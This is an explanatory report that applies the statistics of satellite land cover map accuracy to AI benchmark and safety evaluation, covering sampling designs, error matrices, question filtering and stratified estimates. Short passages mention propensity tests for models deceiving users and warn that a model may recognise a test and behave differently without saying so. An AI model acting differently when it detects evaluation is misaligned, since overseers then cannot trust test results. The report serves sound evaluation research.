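# What the statistics of satellite map accuracy can teach the evaluation of AI capabilities and safety

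## How is a satellite map checked, and what are the matching steps in testing an AI model?

Accuracy assessment is the part of remote sensing (the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft) that estimates how wrong a map is. An assessor picks a limited number of places on the map, finds out what is there by a better method, and uses the comparison to estimate the error of the whole map. Evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) is similar. An evaluator gives an AI model a limited number of tasks, grades the answers, and draws a conclusion about what the model can do or how it will behave once people use it. In both fields, good checks are expensive, so there are fewer of them than people would like.

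Map makers have studied the statistics of map accuracy for about fifty years and have set out their conclusions in a series of guidelines. AI evaluators are at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

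### Land cover maps and their errors

A land cover map divides a region into small squares, or pixels, and labels each one by what covers the ground, such as forest, cropland or water. Map makers train a classification algorithm on places whose cover they already know, then run it on satellite images to produce the labels. Pixels on global maps range from about 10 metres to 500 metres or more across. Governments use land cover maps to report forest loss and greenhouse gas emissions, and climate modellers use them as inputs.

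All of these maps contain errors, partly because land does not divide neatly into categories. Where forest thins out into grassland, the map maker still has to put a boundary somewhere. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) lists confusion at such transitions as a source of error, along with the imagery, the mapping process and the biases of analysts. One pixel can also hold several kinds of cover, such as a paved road running between planted fields (Stehman, 2020, *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*). Some categories depend on how people use the land, which satellites do not sense directly, so pasture may be mapped as natural grassland.

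A map also depends on its maker's choices. In *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* (2019), Stehman and Foody point out that different training data, algorithms or images can produce very dissimilar maps of the same region, and that existing regional and global maps typically disagree about much of the area they cover. A plausible-looking map is therefore weak evidence of what is on the ground. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (2025), Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues call a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis", which nobody should use as a source of information.

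To measure the error, an assessor compares the map with something more accurate, called a reference label. This is the best practical determination of what is on the ground at a given pixel. It may come from a field visit or from a trained interpreter who studies detailed images of the spot. Many people call it "ground truth", a phrase that Tyukavina and colleagues avoid because reference labels contain errors too.

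Nobody can obtain a reference label for every pixel. A square region 100 kilometres on a side holds about 11 million pixels of 30 metres, and an interpreter has to examine each one carefully, so map checkers label only a sample. Stehman explains that precision depends on the number of pixels in the sample and hardly at all on the share of the map they make up. A random sample of 1,000 pixels gives about as precise an estimate for a map of 100 million pixels as for a map of one million. Even so, Tyukavina and colleagues want at least 30% of a mapping project's total budget reserved for this work.

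### The three parts of an assessment

*Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) divides the assessment of a map's accuracy into a sampling design, a response design and an analysis. Later guidelines have kept this division.

The sampling design is the rule for choosing which pixels to check. It starts from a target population, here all the pixels of the map, and a sampling frame, the list or grid from which the assessor draws the sample. The guidelines ask for a probability sample, in which every pixel in the population has some chance of selection and the assessor knows that chance for each pixel drawn. Choosing places near roads because they are easy to reach breaks the rule, since pixels far from any road have no chance of selection. Leaving out the boundaries between kinds of land cover also breaks it, and Stehman and Czaplewski reject this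 shortcut because it typically makes the map look more accurate than it is. They advise project planners to discard any method that is not a standard probability design if nobody can state the chances of selection.

After choosing the pixels, assessors set the response design, the rules for determining each pixel's correct label (the reference label) and what counts as agreement with it. They decide which images or field visits to rely on, how much of the surroundings an interpreter should consider, and what to do when two interpreters disagree. The reference label must be more accurate than the map, and interpreters should not know the map's label.

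Whether a map label counts as correct depends on how the response design defines each class. Suppose a forestry company has felled the trees in a pixel and plans to replant. A map that marks the pixel as cleared is right if the response design defines forest as the presence of trees, but wrong if it defines forest as a use of land, because the land is still used for forestry.

The analysis turns the comparisons into estimates of accuracy. It specifies the measures of accuracy, the formulas for estimating them, and the standard error of each estimate, which is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. The formulas have to match the sampling design. For example, the formulas for a simple random sample give wrong answers when the sample deliberately over-represents rare classes.

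An easier check, familiar to developers of machine-learning systems, is to hold back part of the training data and test the algorithm on it. Tyukavina and colleagues consider this useful for choosing and tuning an algorithm, but not as a measure of the map's accuracy. The training locations may not be a random sample of the region. Any labelling mistakes in the training data also recur in the part held back, which tends to make the map look more accurate than it is.

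### Reading an error matrix

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 pixels, each with the same chance of selection, from a map that shows where people have cleared forest. The assessor tabulates the map's labels against the reference labels in an error matrix, also called a confusion matrix. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reference: cleared | Reference: not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: cleared** | 180 | 80 | 260 |
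| **Map: not cleared** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The map correctly identifies 180 clearings and has 720 true negatives. It misses 20 real clearings (omission errors) and marks 80 that do not exist (commission errors).

Overall accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label, which here is (180 + 720) / 1,000, or 90%. It estimates the chance that a pixel picked at random from the whole map is correct.

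User's accuracy is the share of pixels marked as a given class that really belong to it. Someone using the map can use it to judge how far to trust a label. Of the 260 pixels marked as cleared, 180 really are, so the user's accuracy for cleared land is 180 / 260, or 69.2%. A forest ranger who visited a random selection of the marked places would find no clearing on about three trips in ten.

Producer's accuracy measures how much of the real clearing the map caught, which is what the map maker wants to know. The sample has 200 truly cleared pixels and the map marks 180 of them as cleared, so producer's accuracy is 180 / 200, or 90%. It equals the overall accuracy here only by coincidence. Machine-learning researchers call user's accuracy "precision" and producer's accuracy "recall".

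A map that labelled every pixel "not cleared" would score 80% on the same sample without finding a single clearing, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The problem is worse for rarer classes. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) describes a region with 2% forest loss, where a map showing nothing but forest would be 98% accurate and useless. This is why the guidelines recommend reporting user's and producer's accuracy for every class. Some researchers combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 78.3%. The F1 score does not show which kind of error dominates, and that matters to the people using the map. An agency sending officers out to stop illegal logging wants few false detections and may accept some omissions. A scientist searching for every trace of a rare change would usually accept more false detections to avoid omissions.

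The matrix also shows that counting pixels on the map can give the wrong area. The map classifies 26% of the sample as cleared, but the reference labels classify only 20% that way, so the map overstates the clearing by almost a third. For this reason, map makers who follow the guidelines estimate area from the reference labels. The shares here can be read directly from the counts only because every pixel had the same chance of selection.

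### How the map guidelines developed

The basic tools are old; Stehman and Foody found error matrices in a 1970 crop-mapping paper in the first volume of the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment*. But the checks were often rough. For a 1975 paper, people with no experience of radar images tried to identify 32 test objects in Melbourne, Florida, and the paper simply reported the proportion they got right. In 1980, a team mapping a wetland in South Carolina checked its map along two lines across the site that it had not placed at random, and gave omission and commission errors without standard errors. Papers of this period often treated a map as acceptable if it was 85% accurate, a threshold that Stehman and Foody criticise.

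Accuracy assessment was widely accepted by 1998, but Stehman and Czaplewski wrote that year that nobody had fully described the basic structure of a statistically rigorous assessment. Their three-part scheme supplied that description. In 2006 the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, produced a first protocol for assessing global land cover maps.

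In a 2014 journal paper, Olofsson and colleagues extended the guidance to maps of change, where the class of interest is usually rare. They made eight recommendations, among them a probability sample, confidence intervals for every estimate, and a record of any departure from good practice. They chose the word "good" over "best" because they expected methods to improve and did not think one procedure would suit every project. In 2019 Stehman and Foody set out six criteria: an assessment should be relevant to the map, statistically rigorous, quality assured, reliable, transparent and reproducible. The current CEOS protocol, by Tyukavina and colleagues (November 2025), adds guidance on estimating area and on newer sources of reference data, and ranks maps by how thoroughly their makers have validated them.

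Most of the current procedure for checking maps was already in use in 1980. Later guidelines mainly tightened the statistics by requiring random selection, formulas that fit the sampling design, and a stated margin of error.

### What AI evaluators test

The most familiar kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure and compare models. NIST, for example, has analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model's score is usually an average, the share of tasks it got right.

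A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as by building a weapon or attacking a computer system. An average score is of limited use because a malicious user needs only one approach that works. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that draw out the model's best performance.

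Other evaluations test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than what it is able to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), calls these propensity evaluations. They include tests of how often a model misbehaves, such as by deceiving its user, and the natural result of such a test is a rate. The guide also distinguishes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with an ordinary resource such as an internet search, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. A model may be capable of serious harm and hardly ever attempt it, so a result from one kind of evaluation cannot replace a result from another.

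### Matching the steps

The comparison between mapping and AI evaluation is mostly new to this report, but some of it has been published before. For example, Tyukavina and colleagues include a table that translates their accuracy measures into machine learning terms. The pairing of the three parts is an analogy, meant to explore how far the comparison holds.

| Part | Satellite map | AI model |
|---|---|---|
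| Sampling design | Choose the pixels to check | Choose the tasks to set |
| Response design | Determine the correct label and what counts as agreement | Fix the answer key and the grading rules |
| Analysis | Estimate accuracy and its standard error | Compute the score and its uncertainty |

The two fields already differ in the first row. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks and pick those that suit their purpose. Selecting by judgement may be sensible, but it doesn't provide the known selection probabilities that the map maker's formulas depend on.

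Grading is a closer match. For a multiple-choice question, the response design is little more than a list of right answers. For an open-ended task, evaluators write a rubric, a set of criteria for each possible mark, and a person or another AI model applies it. As with the felled forest, the result can depend on a definition. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the problem counts as solved under a rule that requires at least one success, but as failed under a rule that requires success in most attempts.

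In AI testing, the ordinary benchmark score corresponds to a map's overall accuracy. The full error matrix is useful whenever an AI system sorts things into classes. Suppose the 1,000 units above were requests to a chatbot, and a filter flagged 260 of them as harmful. Its precision would be 69.2%, so nearly a third of the flagged requests would be innocent, and it would let through 20 of the 200 harmful ones. Reporting only that the filter was "90% accurate" would hide both error rates.

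NIST's draft guidance also has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In the middle stage, evaluators must get the model to produce the answers they will grade, whereas map assessors check labels that already exist. A model's answer varies with the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows and the company whose servers run the model, and it can vary even between identical requests. The International Network's guide therefore treats producing answers separately from grading them. Grading should be the same for every model under comparison, but prompts may have to differ if the aim is to see what each model can do at its best.

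Maps have two further advantages, and much of the statistical method depends on them. The first is that a map made of pixels is a finite grid, so a computer can list every pixel and draw a random sample from the whole map. Assessors sometimes cannot get a reference label, because cloud hides the place or the journey is too dangerous, but they know which pixels are missing and can report how many. There is no comparable list of the tasks that people will give to an AI model.

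The second is that checking a map does not change it. A pixel marked "forest" carries that label whether or not an interpreter looks at it, so the checked pixels can represent the unchecked ones. This assumption may fail for a language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

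## Which tasks or places does an accuracy score speak for?

The way an assessor picks which pixels to check decides which population an accuracy estimate describes. In an invented example, half of a map's pixels lie near a road, where the map is right 95% of the time, and half lie far from any road, where it is right 75% of the time. The whole map is therefore 85% accurate. An assessor who checks only the roadside pixels, because they are easy to reach, will get an estimate close to 95%. Checking 100,000 of them brings the standard error below 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate is still about 10 points too high. A random sample of 1,000 pixels from the whole map has a larger standard error, about 1.1 points, but gives an estimate of 85% on average.

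The random sample works even if the assessor doesn't know that roads matter, because it contains roadside and remote pixels in roughly their true proportions. The same is true of every other feature that might affect accuracy, including those nobody has thought of. This is the main attraction of design-based inference, in which the validity of an estimate rests on the random selection rather than on a theory of how errors arise. Tyukavina and colleagues define its terms by considering all the samples that the same design could have produced. A formula is unbiased if its average over all those samples equals the true value, though the estimate from any one sample may be far off.

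The guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each of its parts. In the example, 85% is wrong for both halves of the map. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise caution with maps validated only at the global scale, and encourage anyone using such a map for one region to reassess its accuracy there.

### Leaving part of the population out

Map makers often worry about checking a map in the places where the algorithm was trained, but the CEOS protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues advises against excluding those areas, or a buffer around them, from the validation sample. The training areas are part of the map, and people will use the map there too, so an accuracy estimate that leaves them out is valid only for the remaining area. The protocol makes an exception when the training and reference data both come from the same clusters, such as a limited set of detailed images. Each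 cluster should then be used for either training or validation, but not both, because otherwise the validation pixels would tend to lie closer to training data than a typical pixel does.

*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide for map makers who use machine learning, recommends keeping the regions used for validation out of the training data. This is compatible with drawing the validation sample from the whole map if the assessor draws the sample first and the map maker then trains on other data. But if the map maker keeps entire regions out of training, the map may be worse there than elsewhere, which would make the accuracy estimate somewhat pessimistic. The guide's two main examples, both recent products, show that current practice is mixed. WorldCereal, a cropland map, was validated against a probability sample, while ECHOSAT,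 a map of forest canopy height, was evaluated on its own test set.

AI evaluators face the same choice when they remove questions that resemble a model's training data. The score then measures how well the model answers unfamiliar questions. That is reasonable to measure, but users will also ask familiar questions, so the model may perform better for them than the score suggests.

### The dispute over spatial validation

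Ecologists have argued for years about what to do when no probability sample exists, which is the usual case. Many large maps of vegetation or soil depend on field data collected for another purpose. Mapmakers judge these maps by cross-validation, which holds back each part of the training data in turn and tests the model on it. They traditionally split the data at random.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argued that this routine makes poor maps look good. They wanted to explain why two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass (the weight of living trees above ground) showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both had good validation statistics. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees from five countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre pixels, then trained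 a common type of machine-learning model to predict biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. Under random cross-validation, the model accounted for about half of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53).

Nearby forests tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation, and in these data the similarity extended to about 120 kilometres. The inventories lay in dense clusters, so a randomly chosen test pixel almost always had training pixels nearby. When the researchers split the data into 44 geographic clusters and tested the model on clusters it had not trained on, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was 26%, hardly better than the 27.7% from predicting the average everywhere. The researchers also tested single pixels after removing all training data within a given radius. R² was about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model that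 used only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the one with all the satellite and climate data.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with a simulation in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then drew 500 training pixels, trained a model, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of the pixels.

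| Layout of training pixels | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | Separate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic because it tests only predictions made far from training data, while much of a map may be close to it. Wadoux and colleagues also reject the idea that test points must be far from training points. If an assessor picks the test points at random, the random selection provides all the independence the estimate needs. Some test points will be near training data, as they should be, because part of the map is too.

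Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, points out that the two papers partly addressed different questions. The accuracy of a particular map over a particular area is a fixed quantity that a probability sample can estimate. Testing on distant regions is a sensible way to study a different quantity, how well a model would do in regions without training data. Rolf adds that the two sides also make different assumptions about the data, since probability samples are still far from standard in this field.

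On the narrow question of map accuracy, Wadoux and colleagues have the better argument. But their simulation also confirms Ploton and colleagues' main warning, because random cross-validation overstated the accuracy of maps built on clustered data, and the African inventories were strongly clustered. The 0.14 is not the accuracy of the African map either, since some of that map lies close to the inventories. Ploton and colleagues partly took this view themselves when they mapped the R² to expect at each place, given its distance from the nearest training pixel.

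Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, develop that idea. They describe a consensus that an independent probability sample is ideal, and look for the best substitute when one isn't available. They reran the Amazon simulation and added two layouts, one moderately clustered and one in which the model had to predict for an entirely new region. For each layout, they compared the distances from the map's pixels to the nearest training points with the distances that cross-validation produces. Random splits put the test points too close to the training data in every layout except the random one, while splitting by spatial blocks put them too far away in every layout except the new region. They recommend splitting the data so that the cross-validation distances match the distances for the map's pixels, and report that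 this gave the most reliable estimates across the layouts. Unlike a probability sample, this method still relies on distance being a good proxy for difficulty.

Something similar could be done for AI benchmarks, although Linnenbrink and colleagues write only about maps. An evaluator would find out how far the tasks people give a model are from its training data, then choose test tasks at similar distances. The obstacle is measuring that distance, because tasks don't have coordinates as pixels do. Someone would have to invent a scale and show that it predicts failure.

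### How benchmark makers choose their questions

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how AI researchers choose test questions. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark's makers had defined, built and scored it.

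Of these benchmarks, 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking questions from readily available datasets. A further 27.0% used it in part, though the paper elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total share. Random sampling from a defined set of tasks was less common, playing some part in 17.1% of the benchmarks and serving as the only method in 7.0%. More than half (55.2%) at least partly used targeted sampling, in which researchers define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Researchers selected some items by fixed rules in 46.2% of the benchmarks.

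Deliberately selecting questions may cover important topics that a small random sample would miss, but it provides no design-based way to generalise from those questions to the rest. Convenience sampling has the added problem that a dataset's original purpose shapes its contents. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on AIME questions is weak evidence of how well a model solves problems with larger numbers.

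The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review covers only published benchmarks, so it does not show how AI companies choose tasks for their internal tests.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

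Some benchmark makers choose questions because models got them wrong. The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines that Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025. They tried candidate questions on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The best score in their paper was 8%.

Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. A benchmark maker then filters the pool, keeping only the 100 questions that A got wrong. If A repeats its answers, it scores 0% on the new benchmark while B scores about 90%, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool. If A's mistakes were instead pure chance, with a 90% probability of a correct answer on every question, A would also score about 90% on a second attempt. Real models fall somewhere between these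 two cases.

So the low early scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* came partly from the filter, and they don't estimate how often the models of that time could answer expert questions in general. Questions that those models could answer had no chance of selection, and no later adjustment can correct for their absence. Scores of newer models are easier to interpret. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so it could answer most of a set of questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

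*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, applies a similar filter to questions that are easy for people. The researchers built its 544 questions from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their error rate on easy questions in general is probably lower than the 2% to 4% found here, because the researchers started from known failures. The same five models averaged 86% when the researchers required consistently right answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That drop comes from the stricter response design, not from the choice of questions.

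Looking for failures is a good way to find a model's weaknesses. Map makers do it too, through active learning, collecting extra training data in places where their algorithm performs badly. Tyukavina and colleagues accept this for training data but require a probability sample for the accuracy assessment. A benchmark maker could both find weaknesses and measure accuracy by keeping the questions that the models failed and a random share of those they passed, say one in 20, and publishing that share. Every question in the pool would then have a known chance of selection, and with suitable weights the benchmark could yield a score for the whole pool as well as for the hard part.

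### Why more data does not remove the bias

The people who review an AI system's conversations often see a biased sample of them, for example because a user complained or an automatic filter flagged the conversation. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this with PRISM, a public dataset in which people chatted with language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. At each turn, a participant saw several responses and chose one to continue with. The dataset contains all 68,371 ratings, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the true averages.

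Participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average, and the ones they rejected 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then calculated average satisfaction as though they had sampled at random. Suppose participants had chosen 40% of all responses. The true average would be 65.1, but chosen responses would make up about 26% of the biased sample, and its average would be around 61.4, however large the sample was.

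This happened in the simulation, which Kawano and colleagues repeated 100 times across 63 groups of conversations. The bias persisted as they added more ratings, but the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

At the smallest sample size, 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03, and the researchers say the resulting bias matches that of a typical online opt-in survey. Having an AI model predict all the ratings and then correcting the predictions with the human ones would not help, since the correction would come from the same biased sample. The AI judge that Kawano and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper barely detected the difference that drove the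 selection. Its scores for chosen and rejected responses were about 5 points apart, while the participants' own ratings were about 28 points apart.

Unlike researchers running a simulation, an evaluator with a folder of flagged conversations usually does not know how the selection worked. Kawano and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from the labelled data alone whether an assumed correction is right, so they recommend probability samples.

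### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Most evaluations use existing benchmarks, whose questions nobody drew at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026, analyzes what evaluators can still infer from a model's score on such a benchmark. It distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential questions similar to them, an imaginary larger set that statisticians call a superpopulation.

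Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no sampling error, because the evaluator has checked the whole population. If the 200 questions count as a random draw from a superpopulation, 80% is an estimate of the model's accuracy on that superpopulation, with a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 86%. If a model's answers vary between attempts, its benchmark accuracy is also uncertain, but running each question more times reduces that uncertainty. Repeated runs also reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on the superpopulation, but only up to a point. Reducing it further requires more questions.

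The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Many evaluators report a single score without stating which accuracy they mean.

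Keller and colleagues also apply the generalized linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields. It treats each answer as the result of the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the data. In their tests it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires further assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

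This is model-based inference, which assumes a statistical model of how the data arose and so does not require a probability sample. Assuming a superpopulation lets an evaluator calculate a margin of error and make a claim about more than the fixed list of questions. But the superpopulation consists, by definition, of questions similar to those in the benchmark, so any collection of questions is representative of some superpopulation. The assessor who checked only roadside pixels could calculate a valid interval for "pixels similar to these", and it would exclude the map's true accuracy. A benchmark's interval accounts for chance in drawing questions from the imagined set, but not for the possibility that the benchmark's makers imagined the wrong set, which may well be the larger error for decisions about real use.

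Kawano and colleagues treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population and estimate its average from a random sample, without assuming a superpopulation. That average is a fixed number about things that exist, so its meaning does not change when users or AI systems do. The claim is narrower, and generalising beyond the evaluation set takes a separate argument.

### There is no list of all tasks

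The main objection to applying map statistics to AI is that AI tasks have no sampling frame equivalent to a map's pixel grid, and it is not clear how to count them. This is a serious problem for any score meant to measure performance on tasks in general. But most decisions require something narrower, and evaluators have several options in those cases.

An evaluator has to start by naming the population. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, uses the example of text that demeans social groups. The population should be the outputs of typical use if the aim is to learn what a typical user will encounter, but the outputs of adversarial use may be a better choice if the aim is to develop protections against misuse. The same system can produce demeaning text at very different rates in the two populations, so a reader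 cannot interpret a rate without knowing which population it describes.

For a system already in use, the conversation logs can serve as the sampling frame. Each conversation can be given a known chance of selection, and the main work left is grading. Kawano and colleagues cite a team at Pinterest that does much the same with the platform's content, using a daily random sample to estimate how common policy violations are. Sampling real use also makes it harder for a model to detect a test and behave differently. However, the results describe past use by existing customers and may go out of date when the system or its users change. An ordinary random sample may also miss rare kinds of misuse.

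Many safety decisions have to be made before a system is released, when there are no logs of its use. Replaying conversations from an older system doesn't solve this problem. Wallach and colleagues explain that what a user types depends on what the system has just answered, so conversations with the new system would have gone differently. Evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, and would need to show that the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

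Evaluators can also declare a pool of tasks, publish it or at least describe how it was assembled, and sample from it at random. Kawano and colleagues tested this on an existing collection of benchmark questions in 34 categories, using a model whose result on every question was known. They repeatedly drew 10% of the questions in each category. The resulting 95% intervals contained the category's true score 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.2% when they drew 30% of the questions. The estimates for single categories were rough, with a typical error of about 8 points at 10% and 4 points at 30%. They also cite research on methods that use earlier models' results to choose informative questions. None of those methods consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

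A declared pool gives a sound estimate for that pool, but how well the pool represents anything else remains a matter of judgement. Because the pool is declared, critics can inspect it, name what is missing and propose additions.

Evaluators who want to generalise beyond both logs and pools have to use model-based inference. Tyukavina and colleagues accept it as statistically valid for maps, although assessors have made limited use of it, and consider it critical to check whether the assumed model is tenable. An AI evaluator could do part of this check by holding out whole categories of tasks, predicting an AI system's scores on them from its scores on the other categories, and comparing the predictions with the results. Ploton and colleagues did much the same by holding out entire clusters of forest. Wrong predictions would give the evaluator good reason not to generalise, but even accurate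 ones would be evidence only about the kinds of task that somebody thought to include.

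## How does an uneven sample yield a fair estimate with an error bar?

A random sample can give some units a higher chance of selection than others. Rare or error-prone parts of a population often need extra checks, so assessors divide the population into strata and draw a separate random sample from each. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend this design, called stratified random sampling, as a good general-purpose choice for maps. The estimate then has to correct for the over-representation of the strata that were sampled more heavily.

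Suppose an evaluator has an invented pool of 10,000 tasks, sorted by difficulty, and draws 100 from each group.

| Stratum | Tasks in pool | Share of pool | Sampled | Correct | Tasks each sampled one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 80% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 15% | 100 | 70 | 15 |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 100 | 30 | 5 |

The model answers 195 of the 300 sampled tasks correctly, a raw score of 65%. But hard tasks make up a third of the sample and only a twentieth of the pool. Each easy task had a 1 in 80 chance of being selected, so each sampled easy task represents 80 in the pool. The estimated number of correct answers in the pool is (95 × 80) + (70 × 15) + (30 × 5) = 8,800, or 88%.

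The same calculation works for any inclusion probabilities, provided none is zero. Call a task's inclusion probability π and its score y. The task adds y/π to the estimated total when the evaluator draws it, and nothing otherwise. Over repeated samples it adds π × y/π on average, which is y, so the estimated total is correct on average. With strata, this simplifies to multiplying each stratum's accuracy p by its share of the population W and adding up the results:

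estimate = sum of W × p

The standard error follows from two facts. The evaluator samples each stratum independently, so the variances add up, and multiplying an estimate by W multiplies its variance by W². For a sample of n tasks in each stratum, Olofsson and colleagues give:

variance = sum of W² × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The easy stratum contributes 0.000307, the medium one 0.000048 and the hard one 0.000005, for a total of 0.000360. The square root of that total is 0.019, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 92%. Strictly, the evaluator should also multiply each stratum's term by one minus the fraction of its tasks in the sample. This finite population correction is needed because the tasks already checked are no longer uncertain. Here it lowers the standard error only from 1.90 to 1.88 points.

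### Dividing the sample among the strata

The easy tasks cause 85% of the variance because they make up most of the pool, even though the model rarely fails them. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that, for a fixed number of checks, the variance is smallest when the number sampled from each stratum is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). In the example this means 197 easy, 77 medium and 26 hard tasks, which lowers the standard error for the whole pool to 1.5 points. But it doubles the standard error for the hard tasks alone, from 4.6 to about 9 points. The equal split is therefore better for an evaluator who cares most about hard tasks. Its overall score is almost as precise as that of a simple random sample of 300, which would contain only about 15 hard tasks.

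Neyman's rule requires a guess at each stratum's accuracy. A bad guess makes the standard error larger than necessary, but Olofsson and colleagues point out that it does not bias the estimate. When some tasks cost more to run than others, the rule also divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per task. A task that costs four times as much should therefore appear half as often, other things being equal.

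An assessor can also apply weights after drawing a simple random sample, which is called post-stratification. If the sample has too many hard tasks by chance, weighting the hard and easy tasks by their known shares of the pool corrects the imbalance. Olofsson and colleagues recommend this for simple random and systematic samples of maps because it usually gives a more precise estimate.

### Why an error matrix needs shares and not counts

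When strata are sampled at different rates, the raw counts in an error matrix can be badly misleading. Olofsson and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical map of 10 million pixels that marks 2% of them as deforested. They sample 75 of the marked pixels, and 66 really are deforested. They also sample about 565 pixels from the other 98% of the map and find three deforested ones that the map missed.

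In the unweighted sample, the map correctly labels 66 of 69 deforested pixels, a producer's accuracy of 96%. But each pixel sampled from the map's deforested class represents about 2,700 pixels, while each of the three deforested pixels the map missed represents nearly 20,000. With these weights, the map correctly labels about 176,000 of 235,000 deforested pixels, a producer's accuracy of 75%, plus or minus 21 points. User's accuracy remains 88%, because all 75 pixels used to calculate it come from one stratum and have the same weight.

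This is why the map guidelines recommend error matrices that show each cell's estimated share of the total area. The deforested column also gives an estimate of the deforested area. In the example, this is 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158, compared with 18,000 on the map.

### What the weights in a benchmark suite mean

Benchmark suites combine the scores of several tests into one number, often by simple averaging. In the task example, the simple average of 95%, 70% and 30% is 65%, the same as the raw score. This is correct for a population in which easy, medium and hard tasks are equally common. Adding up correct answers across all the questions in a suite also implies a population, one in which each subject is as common as it happens to be in the suite.

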